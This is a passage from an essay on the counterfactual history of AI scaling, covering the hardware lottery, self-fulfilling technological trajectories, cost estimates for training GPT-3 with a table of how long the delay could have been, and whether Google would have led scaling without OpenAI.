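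Hooker thinks the problem is getting worse as manufacturers design chips specifically for today's networks. A new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods they expect to last. Her example of a method likely to suffer is the capsule network, which is meant to help computers recognise objects from unfamiliar angles. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and Google's TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage at once instead of writing one token after another. But Google demonstrated a text diffusion model that year, so the chips had not prevented the method from being developed.

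*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also shape hardware, for instance by writing software for a new kind of chip early enough to create a market for it. The transformer may instead be a case of researchers adapting to the hardware they had, if Branwen is right that its main advantage is efficiency.

Refuting Hooker's theory would require giving a neglected idea suitable hardware and seeing it still lose to its rivals. Hardly anyone has funded such an experiment, and Hooker admits it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different machines. If she is right, though, much of what could have gone differently was settled before OpenAI was founded, because gamers buying graphics cards had already tilted the field towards large neural networks by 2012.

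### Belief as a cause

Other writers think technologies follow a path partly because people expect them to. Donald MacKenzie made this argument long before he wrote about AI, in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance. He rejected the idea that missiles became more accurate through a natural trend. Airliners used similar navigation systems, but once these were accurate enough for airlines, engineers worked on making them cheaper and more reliable. He described a technological trajectory as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people who expect a trend to continue invest in continuing it and avoid whatever they expect to fall behind.

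This combines easily with lock-in. Arthur (1989) notes in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that people can be locked in sooner if they choose based on what they expect others to choose later. A chip maker that expects everyone to train transformers will build chips for transformers, which gives everyone another reason to train them.

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, in *Power and Progress* (2023), focus more on whose beliefs prevail. One of their examples is Ferdinand de Lesseps, who built the Suez Canal without locks and then used his reputation to persuade investors to back the same design at Panama, despite engineers' objections. The project collapsed after some 22,000 workers had died. Acemoglu and Johnson think influential people can steer a technology towards their own vision in the same way, and that societies with stronger opposing voices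 make better choices.

Panama also shows the limits of belief, which was enough to raise money for the canal but not to dig it. If scaling had rested only on shared belief, the models would have stopped improving however many people invested. Shared belief also can't explain why OpenAI tried scaling, because most researchers doubted it before 2020. It can explain why so many others followed within months of seeing that scaling worked.

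*The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote after the Second World War that the most valuable secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built at all, because a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already halfway to solving it. This suggests that OpenAI's main contribution to the race was to show that a very large model was worth its price.

### How long the delay could have been

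GPT-3 cost millions of dollars in 2020, so funding it required a belief in scaling. If the same result had cost $50,000, many university groups could have funded it as a promising experiment, with little prior belief in scaling. The time the price would have taken to fall that far is a rough upper limit on how long the result would have been delayed without OpenAI.

The usual estimate of GPT-3's training cost, $4.6 million, comes from Chuan Li of the cloud company Lambda. It is easy to check. At 28 trillion operations a second, a realistic speed for the GPUs of the time, 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP takes about 3.1 million GPU-hours, which at $1.50 an hour costs $4.7 million. The price then has to fall 92-fold to reach $50,000:

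years = log(92) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

Suppose hardware gets 1.35 times cheaper each year, close to the long-run trend for GPUs. Better methods might also triple efficiency each year. That is slightly faster than the estimate cited in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) that the efficiency of language models doubles every 8.4 months. Gundlach and colleagues' results imply a more pessimistic 1.5-fold yearly gain for someone who trains only small models.

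| What improves | Yearly fall in cost | Years to reach $1 million | Years to reach $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware alone | 1.35-fold | 5 | 15 |
| Hardware, and methods by 1.5-fold | 2-fold | 2 | 6 |
| Hardware, and methods by 3-fold | 4-fold | 1 | 3 |

So a university could have trained its own GPT-3 in 2023 if methods had kept improving quickly, or in 2035 if they had not improved at all. The starting price matters much less than the rate of improvement. Rethink Priorities estimates that the final training run cost $12 million, which adds less than a year to the shortest estimate and about three years to the longest. It also estimates that OpenAI spent $49 million in total, including experiments and failed attempts. If a latecomer had to repeat all of that work, the range would be five to twenty-three years.

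The hardware figure may be too low. Two years after GPT-3, Meta trained its own copy, OPT-175B, for about $1.7 million. That was about a seventh of the estimated $12 million for GPT-3, and much of the saving came from a newer Nvidia chip. If the price had kept falling at that rate, it would have reached $50,000 in less than five years without any better methods. But Nvidia designed that chip with AI customers in mind, and might have improved its chips more slowly if fewer companies had been training large models.

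The main uncertainty is whether methods would have improved without large budgets. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu give a reason to think they would have, because if a better design lowers the error by the same proportion at every size, researchers can find it with small models and scale it up later. Google's researchers found the transformer with only eight GPUs. However, the Baidu researchers used older recurrent networks for their language tests, and Gundlach and colleagues later found that the transformer's advantage over such networks grows with compute. A field limited to small experiments might have invented the transformer without learning how good it was. It would also have struggled to discover the Chinchilla result, which required hundreds of training runs.

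The fifteen-year figure therefore applies to a world in which hardly anyone trained large models, a much bigger change to history than removing OpenAI. Google was already training a chatbot with a third as much compute as GPT-3 used. If Google and a few others had kept training models of that size, many of the better methods would probably have arrived anyway. A delay of one to three years seems more plausible, and a shorter delay would have been more likely if Google had been willing to publish what it learned.

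Falling prices also don't guarantee that anyone will try to train large models, and Branwen complained in 2020 that academics showed almost no interest in them. But graduate students at Brown University had already reproduced GPT-2 on computers that Google lent them, and EleutherAI's volunteers trained a 20-billion-parameter model on chips that a cloud company provided free. Both groups were copying OpenAI, but their work shows that a few enthusiasts can train a large model once they have the hardware.

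### Who would have been in charge

Without OpenAI, Google would most likely have led the scaling of AI models. It had already shown that it would pay for scale when it could see a use for it in a product. By Cottier's figures, the translation system Google introduced in 2016 used about 350 times as much compute as expected from the trend for language systems at the time. Google might have used large models in search and translation for years before letting the public talk to one.

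Without OpenAI, spending would probably have grown more slowly. Google could pay for research out of its advertising profits and had no need to persuade investors that AGI was near, and it declared an emergency over chatbots only after ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI influenced spending more than any other part of this history. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing more than fourfold a year since long before GPT-3, but the contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars came after ChatGPT.

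Slower growth under Google would not have resolved most of Hao's objections. Rethink Priorities is 85% confident that every model comparable to GPT-3 built in the two years after it involved a company with more than $10 million in funding. Without OpenAI there would have been no Anthropic, so even fewer companies would have controlled the technology.

Without OpenAI, DeepMind's brain-inspired research might have gained the most, because it would have had another year or more before large language models took over, and perhaps longer if Google had kept its own results quiet. Ideas that ran badly on the available chips would have gained much less. Capsule networks, for example, were already struggling in 2019, when the largest published language model had 11 billion parameters.
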